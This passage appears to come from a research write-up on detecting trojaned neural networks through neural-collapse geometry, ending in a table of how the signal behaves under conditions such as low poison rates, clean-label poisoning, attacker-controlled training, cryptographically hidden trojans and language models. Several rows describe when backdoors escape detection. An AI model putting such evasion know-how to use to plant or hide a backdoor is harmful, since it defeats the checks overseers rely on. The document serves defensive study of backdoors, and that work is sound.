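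Triggered inputs can therefore form well-separated groups, distinct from the clean inputs. Parekh trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both, and it distinguished them almost perfectly. A defender without examples of the trigger couldn't train such a classifier.

The table lists how the geometric signal should behave under each condition and how good the evidence is.

| Condition | Expected behaviour of the signal | Strength of evidence |
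|---|---|---|
| Final layer fixed as an ETF | Weight lengths and angles look perfect; NC1 unknown | Moderate: one trojaned network, no NC1 reported |
| Poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-100 | NC1 hardly changes; weight lengths become less equal | Moderate: measured, but class imbalance could explain the lengths |
| Very few poisoned images | Groups usually separate, but NC1 barely rises | Separation measured; NC1 inferred |
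| Poison with correct labels | Groups can separate; NC1 rises less than with false labels | Separation measured; NC1 inferred |
| Several target classes | No single class stands out; global NC1 may still rise | Measured for trigger size; NC1 inferred |
| Weights edited after training | NC1 on clean images stays close to normal | Inferred; final-layer signal measured for one attack |
| Clean images only | Little or no signal, except perhaps after heavy poisoning | Weak: inferred from NC4 on GTSRB and one CIFAR-10 network |
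| Attacker controls training | Triggered and genuine images can overlap; NC1 need not rise | Overlap measured; NC1 inferred |
| Cryptographically hidden trojan | No efficient test works | Proved under cryptographic assumptions, for restricted networks |
| Language models | No reliable expectation | Weak: partial collapse, and few studies with differing measures |
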